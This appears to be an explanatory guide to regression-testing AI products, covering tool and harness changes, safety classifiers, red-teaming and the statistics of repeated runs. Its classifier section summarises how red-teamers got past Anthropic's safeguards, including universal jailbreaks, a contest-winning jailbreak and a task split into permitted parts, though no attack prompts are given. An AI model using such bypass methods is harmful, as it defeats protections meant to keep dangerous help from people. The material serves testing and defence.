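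When the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects, statisticians call the difference an *interaction*. The interaction equals the score with both changes, minus the scores with each change alone, plus the baseline score. If the product passes 90% of tests at baseline, 90% with either change alone and 70% with both, the interaction is 70 − 90 − 90 + 90 = −20 percentage points.

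Interactions can also hide a benefit, so a developer who tests an addition by itself may discard something that helps in combination. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested two additions to a small model's harness, a ledger and a file of lessons. With the ledger alone, the score was within noise of the bare model's. With both, it was 0.076 higher on the development tasks and 0.092 higher on held-out tasks.

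Small changes can also add up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that checked each edit to a harness separately and did not detect the combined effect of similar consecutive edits until a visible regression appeared. If the shop tolerates a loss of up to two points per update, five updates that each lower the score by 1.5 points will all pass, and the product will be 7.5 points worse. The shop should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older baseline.

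### A tool's description and its code

A tool has a description, which the model reads before deciding whether to call the tool, and code, which runs when the tool is called. The description includes the tool's name, its parameters and notes on its use. If a developer edits only the description, the model's behavior can change, but the tool's own tests will still pass because the code they run hasn't changed. Editing the code can also affect the model's behavior, because the harness adds the tool's result to the conversation.

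Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, tested edits to tool descriptions and code on simulated customer-service tasks. An optimising agent read traces of past runs and rewrote the tools, while the customer-service agent, based on GPT-4.1, stayed the same. The researchers ran each test task 30 times per version. On telecom tasks, editing both descriptions and code raised the success rate from 29.5% to 36.8%. Editing only descriptions gave 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, although that version also started with less trace material in its prompt. An adapted version of DRAFT, an older method that rewrites only descriptions, lowered the rate to 25.6%, a statistically significant decline. Automatically rewritten tool descriptions therefore need retesting, as rewritten prompts do.

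One of their airline tasks shows how a tool's output can determine whether a customer gets a refund. A customer who had booked about 13 days earlier claimed to have booked only ten hours ago and demanded a full refund. With the lookup tool's original code, the agent received the booking date but accepted the customer's claim and cancelled the reservation. With the new code, the tool also returned the number of hours since booking and a field stating that the 24-hour limit had passed, and the agent refused. Both versions returned correct data, so if a developer removed the extra fields as redundant, no test of the tool's accuracy could flag the change as an error.

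Not every small decline in this study was caused by a change to the tools. On retail tasks, one optimiser returned the tools unchanged, and the rerun still scored 0.92 points below the baseline.

### How much tool edits cost

Three other studies separated the effects of different edits, and their results appear to conflict. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Hunyuan-3-High, with 67 changes to tools in professional tasks. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) used 300 dialogues and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly edit the tools on 123 *MCP servers*, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard. A judge model then gave three leading models scores out of ten.

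| Edit | Xu and colleagues, points | Chattopadhyay and colleagues, points | Liu and colleagues, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description changed | −21.1 | −1.3 | −0.81 |
| Parameters renamed | – | −0.7 | – |
| Tool added | −4.3 | −4.7 | −0.96 |
| Tool removed | −5.3 | – | −0.13 |

The studies disagree most about tool descriptions, partly because they changed the descriptions in different ways. Xu and colleagues made them false, such as by claiming that a file-reading tool worked only with certain file types. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the meaning and added things like outdated examples. Each of their tasks also offered only one tool at the start, so a poor description could not lead the model to choose the wrong one.

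The numbers are also less precise than they look. The 21.1 points correspond to a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and the figures in the same column for adding a tool and removing a tool correspond to one task each. In the small-model study, four runs with the original tools scored between 75.7% and 76.7%, so losses of 0.7 and 1.3 points could easily be noise. The finding that adding a tool lowers scores is better supported, because it appeared in all three studies.

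False tool descriptions are dangerous because the agent may still call the tool without an error, and nothing in the result reveals the misunderstanding. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failures of another model after its input had been altered in various ways. In 27 of the traces, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect altered input in any of the 30. Malformed calls are easier to deal with. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that edited tools caused 22 failures in tasks the model had previously got right, and that a simple format check could detect 20 of them. Asking the model to repair invalid calls raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3%.

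Even a true and helpful tool description can cause a regression. Liu and colleagues describe an agent asked to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city name and got trains from all the stations. Then an edit to the search tool's description added that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just one station in each city, and missed the other trains. Its score fell from a perfect ten to five.

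Across five rounds of edits in the same study, GPT-5.4's average score fell by 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 14.4%. These figures probably overstate the harm of ordinary updates, because the researchers had created the tasks for the original tools. When they tested real older versions of some servers, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the old versions and 7.56 on the current ones, so the real updates had apparently helped on those tasks. The drop still matters to developers whose prompts and workflows are fitted to the current tools, particularly if someone else maintains those tools. Across the servers the researchers collected, 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had been modified or dropped by the latest versions.

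Too many retrieved items can cause the same problem as too many tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that showing a model 100 retrieved items instead of 10 raised the chance of including a relevant one to nearly 100%, but lowered answer accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. A component test that checked only whether the index found a relevant passage would have shown an improvement.

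### Changes to the harness

Harness updates are frequent, and their effects often appear first in token use. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 consecutive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with the same model, on 50 software-repair tasks, twice per release. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and with only 50 tasks some of that variation is chance. Token use rose clearly, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

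Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed every unit and integration test. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that such tests can't catch this kind of regression because they check whether the code runs correctly, not how the model behaves with it. A limit on tokens and tool calls per task would have flagged this release.

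How a harness shortens old history can also have a large effect on success. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared a harness that kept the full history with one that shortened older tool results and responded to stalled work. With a small limit on how much text the model could read at once, the second solved 72 of 169 tasks and the first solved 43. Shortening can also do damage. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell 9.23 points after it modified its own harness. The main cause was a step that compressed the history and deleted information the model still needed. This made runs longer, and the model wrongly treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the history further. Claude Code's caching bug did similar harm.

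Replacing the whole harness does not necessarily change the success rate much. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 difficult tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the old harness. Without the rerun for comparison, a developer might have blamed the new harness for all the changed outcomes.

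There were real exceptions, and they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of tasks. The deficit was associated with responses that reached the output length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses on the difficult tasks. A harness that passed its tests with the old model therefore needs retesting when the model changes, even if the harness's code stays the same.

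## What must be checked when a safeguard classifier changes?

Like the harness, a safeguard classifier needs retesting when the model changes, as well as when the classifier does. A classifier makes two kinds of error. A *miss* lets harmful content through, and a *false block* stops harmless content. For the shop, a miss might let through a fraudulent refund claim, and a false block might stop a genuine complaint from a customer whose card someone else has used. An update that reduces one error often increases the other, so the shop has to measure both.

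### Moving the threshold

A classifier typically scores each message for how harmful it looks and blocks the message if the score is above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores better separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer lowers the threshold.

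| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 97% |
| False-block rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 3 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The lower threshold stops two more harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or 2,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That is too many for a shop worried about $38 frauds, but a developer worried about biological weapons might accept it. A test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests would make the change look like a clear improvement, because misses would fall from 50 to 30 while false blocks would rise only from 5 to 10. The developer therefore has to apply the two error rates to the mix of harmful and harmless requests in real traffic.

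Anthropic deliberately accepts many false blocks on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block anyway. This margin is larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch. It limits the damage when someone gets around the classifiers, because many workarounds unlock only requests within the margin. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

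After retraining a classifier, a developer can't simply keep the old threshold, because the new version may score the same message differently. To compare how well two Anthropic systems resisted attack at the same blocking rate, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set each system's threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But on live traffic, one system blocked 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%, although the two may not have served the same users. They also tested a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). With its threshold also set on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than ordinary classifiers did. The shop should therefore set thresholds on its own traffic and check false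 blocks separately for each slice.

### When the model and the classifier both fail

The model is also a safeguard, since it refuses many harmful requests. Suppose it answers 20% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. Harm gets through only when both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens for 20% × 5% = 1% of harmful requests. If they are not, the same two component scores are compatible with any share from 0%, when the model refuses everything the classifier misses, to 5%, when it answers all of it.

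A classifier that catches more harmful requests can still lead to more harmful answers. Suppose the old classifier misses five of 100 harmful requests, and the model answers one of those five. The new classifier misses only three, but the model answers all three. The number of harmful answers triples even though detection improves from 95% to 97%.

Dependence is plausible in either direction. A harmful request disguised as routine work may get past both the model and the classifier. But a disguise can make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

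Dependence between classifiers also matters when a developer combines them. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. A developer choosing a replacement should therefore check which requests it misses as well as how many.

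End-to-end tests with harmful requests measure the product's risk directly and also cover the software that connects the parts. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs can create effective *jailbreaks*, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, even when the classifier itself is sound.

### Why a new model calls for retesting an old classifier

A classifier that screens answers is trained on example answers. A new model may write longer answers, use different wording or mix refusals with help, so the classifier's error rates on the old model's answers may not apply to the new model's.

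Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, shows how the answers can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports tests on single harmful requests, without a system prompt or the classifiers used in production. The share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so harmful responses rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. A classifier that missed the same proportion of harmful responses as before would let through about three-quarters more of them. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. A classifier that had learned to treat an opening refusal as a sign of a harmless answer could miss these responses. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and with the system prompt of its own chat service the two models had almost the same share of harmless responses, at 99.53% and 99.54%.

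A probe depends even more on the model, because another model's activations have different meanings. The developer has to train a new probe for each new model. The case for retraining a separate classifier is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that guarded different Claude models and judged that the difference in models mattered little, because earlier work had found that resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier. The shop therefore has reason to expect an old classifier to keep working, but would still need to test it with the new model.

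### Published results of classifier updates

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid outside *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

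| System | Serious bypasses / attack queries | Live requests blocked | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for flagged cases | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier for flagged cases | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

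The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few serious bypasses. If the last system were as vulnerable as the third, 198,000 independent queries would produce at most one serious bypass about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward before testing the last two systems, so the systems were not all tested under the same conditions.

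The improvement in false blocks depends on the baseline. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 19 more of 5,000 conversations (0.38%) from Anthropic's chat service. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with this figure. The improvement is much smaller against their own rebuilt version of the older design, which blocked only 0.073% of live requests. Their final system also blocked more than the one before it.

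Anthropic's later announcements usually give a number for only one of the two errors. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say by how much.

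The August update to the biology classifier had the opposite gap. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained it on new data. Biology-related transfers to the less capable model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research requests, but gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much from a smaller safety margin.

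In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Old tests that expect this work to be blocked are now obsolete, like the shop's refund test after the limit rose. Unless the developer relabels them, the new policy will look like a fall in detection.

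Anthropic also tested how well Fable 5.1 and its safeguards resisted attack. An automated attacker could send up to 400 messages per task, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, so it reran the older models on the new set. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Both the model and its classifiers had changed, so this result applies to the new combination and not to either part alone.

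### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the shop sends 300 fraud attempts through its updated product and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible failure rate, called the 95% upper bound. For small *p* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The shop's failure rate is therefore probably below 3/300, or 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure. Comparing two versions that each have some failures requires a different calculation.

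The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the product will receive. Neither assumption is safe when an attacker learns from each block and changes the next attempt. Even without learning, an attacker who made 400 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

10a Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. The rule would put the failure rate below 0.05%. But that bound applies only to the kinds of prompt 10a Labs thought of, and an attacker may think of others. This happened with the third system in the table above. The paid red-teamers sent 569,000 queries and found no single technique that extracted detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside that programme then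 found *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that work on most questions of a given kind, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

An attacker can also reuse a technique once it works. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, in which one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. That team could then have used the jailbreak as often as it liked, however rare such discoveries are.

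Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working attack from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers split a task into parts that Anthropic's policy allows and completed the attack with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own, and it does not count these sessions as safeguard failures, but a developer with a broader definition would.

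### Repeating the attacks after each update

Rerunning old attacks is a useful regression test, but the developer may have trained the new classifier on them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can fit a classifier to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming. Their last system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, with rewards of up to $35,000. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers three times in the twelve weeks after its launch, which leaves little time for a human red-teaming campaign between updates.

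Automation may make it practical to run fresh attacks after every update. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with its *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The bounties ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026 and tested its classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

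The automated system saves enough time for developers to repeat these tests more often. How much money it saves is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't report its computing cost. Anthropic also evaluated its own system, and only on biological weapons. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the experts who broke the third system were working outside the bounty, so an automated system that beats a bounty may still miss things an expert could find.

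## How many runs does it take to tell a regression from chance?

The same version of an AI product gives different results on different runs, so a developer should compare repeated runs of the old version before comparing it with a new one. The spread between those runs shows how large a drop has to be before it suggests a regression rather than chance.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times with nothing changed. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation, a measure of how far scores scatter around their average, was 1.5 points. With that much scatter, two runs of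 an identical agent will differ by more than two points about a third of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause tiny differences, which grow. In one task on the web framework Django, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that wrote "Let me search" looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

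Results on shorter tasks vary less from run to run. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that need only one round of tool calls. Over ten runs at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. They also report that harmless rewording of the request caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. That ratio seems inflated, because it compares item-by-item variation from rewording with whole-score variation from rerunning. Measured item by item, the variation for Gemini 3.5 Flash is about 19 points from rewording and 11 from rerunning.

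Some tasks also vary more than others between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios, while 15 passed every time and one always failed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a business-software task whose scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs from the same starting state. The shop may find that results vary for complicated refunds but not for order lookups, in which case it should use most of its repeat runs on the refunds.

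### What a single run misses

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often single runs are misleading about individual test items. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3), ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli used an index that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The index is the change in an item's pass rate divided by the standard error of that change, and a change counts as reliable if the index exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points, but its pass rate fell reliably on 10.3% of items.

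For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared single runs at temperature zero. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). An item that falls from nine passes in ten to six in ten, for example, will often pass in both single runs, so the comparison misses the change. Single runs also flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. That 25% is a share of the flagged items, not of the unchanged items as stated in the paper's abstract. Single runs flagged only about 5% of the unchanged items.

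The 42% is a rough figure because the index is lenient. For Llama, it counts a change of two passes in ten as reliable, though a borderline item can easily change that much by chance. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the 95th percentile was 229 "reliable" declines, not far below the 270 in the real data. For Qwen, the real count of 254 was below the shuffled figure of 299. Under Xu and Wu's stricter test, which didn't have this problem, single runs missed an even larger share.

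### From 90% to 80%

Suppose the shop's agent has passed 90% of its refund tests over so many runs that the shop can treat the figure as exact. The shop wants to notice if an update lowers the rate to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants 90% *power*, which is the probability that a test detects a real regression of a stated size.

If the true pass rate is *p*, the observed rate over *n* runs scatters around it with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 0.3/√*n* at 90% and 0.4/√*n* at 80%. The shop raises an alarm when the observed rate falls below some line. To keep false alarms at 5%, the line has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To give 90% power, it has to be 1.282 standard deviations above 80%. Both distances must fit into the gap of 0.1:

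0.1 = (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) / √*n*

This gives an *n* of about 100, with the alarm line at about 85%.

Usually the old version's pass rate is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, so its noise counts too. The formula that Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives for this case is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1²

or 215 runs per version. A common variant, which averages the two pass rates when setting the alarm line, gives 217. The shop therefore needs about 434 runs in total, more than four times as many as with a known baseline. Smaller drops are much more expensive to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 750 runs per version.

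The same reasoning applies to whole-suite scores. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median scatter they measured, each version needs nine full runs of the 500 tasks to detect a two-point change and 36 to detect a one-point change. These figures assume 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate split between rises and falls.

However, a benchmark score is uncertain because of both the model's randomness and the limited choice of problems, and more runs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that on one coding benchmark, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. To learn how its agent will handle requests it hasn't collected yet, the shop will soon need more tasks rather than more runs. Zhou recommends two or three runs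 per task, mainly to measure how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness.

### Counting flips in both directions

A suite of different tasks is more informative if both versions run the same ones. The tester can then ignore tasks that both versions pass or both fail, and count only the flips, where the result changed. If the update made no overall difference, a flip is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The tester can therefore treat the flips like coin tosses and calculate how likely an imbalance at least that large would be by chance. This is McNemar's test.

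Suppose 100 tasks produce nine negative flips and six positive ones, a net fall of three points. A fair coin gives at least nine heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a regression. If 1,000 tasks produce 90 negative flips and 60 positive ones, the net fall is still three points, but chance alone would produce at least 90 negative flips out of 150 less than 1% of the time.

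The number of tasks needed depends on the net fall *d* and the share of tasks that flip in either direction, *f*:

*n* = (1.645√*f* + 1.282√(*f* − *d*²))² / *d*²

For a three-point fall with 15% of tasks flipping, this gives about 1,400 tasks, again with 5% false alarms and 90% power. A suite of 200 tasks would detect the same fall less than a third of the time. If only 5% of tasks flipped, about 470 would be enough, but 15% is realistic, at least for hard benchmarks. When Xu and Wu drew one run at random for each item and model, 14.7% of the results flipped. Many flips are due to chance, so running each task several times and comparing the averages can reduce them.

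### Stopping early

It's tempting to watch the results come in and stop as soon as they look bad. This produces too many false alarms, because every look is another opportunity for one. A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks by setting its stopping rules in advance. The best-known one, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, works as follows for the fall from 90% to 80%:

1. Start a running total at zero.
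2. After each pass, subtract 0.118, which is ln(0.9/0.8). After each failure, add 0.693, which is ln(0.2/0.1). These numbers reflect how much likelier each result is under one pass rate than under the other.
3. If the total reaches 2.89, or ln(0.90/0.05), stop and report a regression.
4. If the total falls to −2.25, or ln(0.10/0.95), stop and report a pass.
5. Otherwise run the test again, up to a limit chosen beforehand.

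Five failures in a row are enough for the test to stop and report a regression, and 20 passes in a row are enough for it to stop and report a pass. If the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half the fixed number. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for this example, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases.) A true pass rate near 85% takes longest, about 80 runs on average and sometimes many more. If the test reaches the run limit first, the verdict is *inconclusive*.

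Inconclusive results also occur with a fixed number of runs. Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of at least 85%. If the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so the shop can't tell whether the agent meets the requirement. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. The agent would fail if the whole interval lay below 85%. The shop should decide before the test whether an inconclusive result blocks the release or calls for more runs, because otherwise someone with a deadline will probably count it as a pass.

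### Testing many slices

If the shop tests 20 independent slices with a 5% false-alarm rate on each, at least one will raise an alarm 64% of the time when nothing has changed.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction brings this back to 5%. The tester orders the slices from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that bad if nothing had changed. The first slice counts as a regression if its *p*-value is no more than 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The limit for the second is 0.05/19, and so on. Once a slice exceeds its limit, neither it nor any slice after it counts. This correction suits a rule that blocks a release. Xu and Wu used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is better for producing a list of items for someone to inspect.

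The correction either lowers the test's power or requires more runs, which cost money. At the 0.0025 limit, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% against a known baseline takes about 184 runs per slice instead of about 100. The shop can reduce this increase by choosing a few slices to test in advance, such as refunds and fraud, and only inspecting the others.

### No detected decline is not equivalence

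If a test finds no significant decline, the new version may be as good as the old one, or the test may have been too small to detect one. To tell these apart, the developer states the largest acceptable decline before the test and accepts the new version only if the confidence interval excludes any larger decline.

Suppose the margin, the largest acceptable decline, is three percentage points. On 1,000 paired tasks, an update causes 70 negative and 65 positive flips, a net decline of half a point. The largest decline consistent with this result at 95% confidence is about 2.4 points, so the update passes. On 200 tasks, 14 negative and 13 positive flips also give a net decline of half a point, but the data are consistent with a decline of up to 4.8 points. Neither decline is statistically significant, but only the larger test rules out an unacceptable one. This one-sided check is called a *non-inferiority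 test*. An *equivalence test* must also rule out an improvement larger than the margin.

Bhardwaj's rule for regressions doesn't include this check. Under the rule, the result is a pass if the test had enough power and found no significant decline. Equivalence is hard to show for single items too. Even with 50 runs per item and a 20-point margin, 375 of Xu and Wu's 2,700 comparisons were inconclusive.

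### How an imperfect judge hides a decline

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. That is reasonable when code checks whether $38 left the payment system, but a judge model that reads the agent's reply makes mistakes. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out, the expected score is

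judged score = true accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate

Verint, a maker of customer-service software, estimated on its own test questions that a judge passes 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of incorrect ones. If a product's true accuracy is 90%, this judge passes 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 85.2% of its answers. If accuracy falls to 80%, the judge passes 79.9%. A true drop of ten points therefore shows up as 5.3 points, and detecting it against a known baseline takes about 430 runs, compared with 100 for a judge that makes no errors.

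The true accuracy equals the judged score minus the false-positive rate, all divided by the difference between the two rates, here 0.53. This correction removes the bias, but the extra runs are still needed because the division also magnifies the noise. The two rates are also estimates, based on a limited number of answers graded by people. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 such answers to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide, however many test items the judge grades.

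A judge may also be better at grading one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Qwen's false lead to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. The shop should therefore have people grade some answers from both the old and the new version.

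### How Verint replaced a retiring model

Verint had built its question-answering service on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose a successor. The service answers about 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for call-centre staff. It gives the model a question and some source documents, and the model must return a cited answer in a fixed XML format or state that it doesn't know.

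Eleven models passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Verint then dropped two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because they could not reliably produce the XML. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.

Three people then graded a random selection of answers together, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They worked out rules for borderline cases as they went and caught some of their own mistakes, such as one grader misreading a rule about pensioners' benefits. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders with these human verdicts. They dropped one public test set, SQuAD, because it produced too few wrong answers for calibration, and kept the public set HotpotQA and Verint's internal questions. The best grader was Claude 4 Sonnet, a judge model instructed to trust the source documents over the reference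 answer. Its false-positive rate of 0.375 on the internal questions is based on only 14 wrong answers, five of which it accepted. The 90% interval for that rate runs from 0.19 to 0.58, so a true ten-point drop could be measured as a drop of about 3 to 7 points.

Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to include this uncertainty in the comparison. It draws a plausible pair of error rates for the judge, uses them to compute the probability that each graded answer is correct, and averages the difference between the two models. Repeating this many times gives an estimate and a 90% interval. However, the calculation assumes that every answer has a 50% chance of being correct before the judge sees it. At the average error rates, this makes an accepted answer 71% likely to be correct and a rejected one 13%. The judge's errors already shrink the gap between the models, and the calculation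 shrinks it further instead of correcting for them. A true ten-point decline would appear as 5.3 points in the judge's grades and as about three in the estimate. The directions of the differences in the following table are therefore more reliable than their sizes.

| Model | Internal questions, change in points (90% interval) | HotpotQA, change in points (90% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
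| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Finalist |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped, too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Finalist |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Finalist |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | Dropped, worse style |
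| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for file processing |
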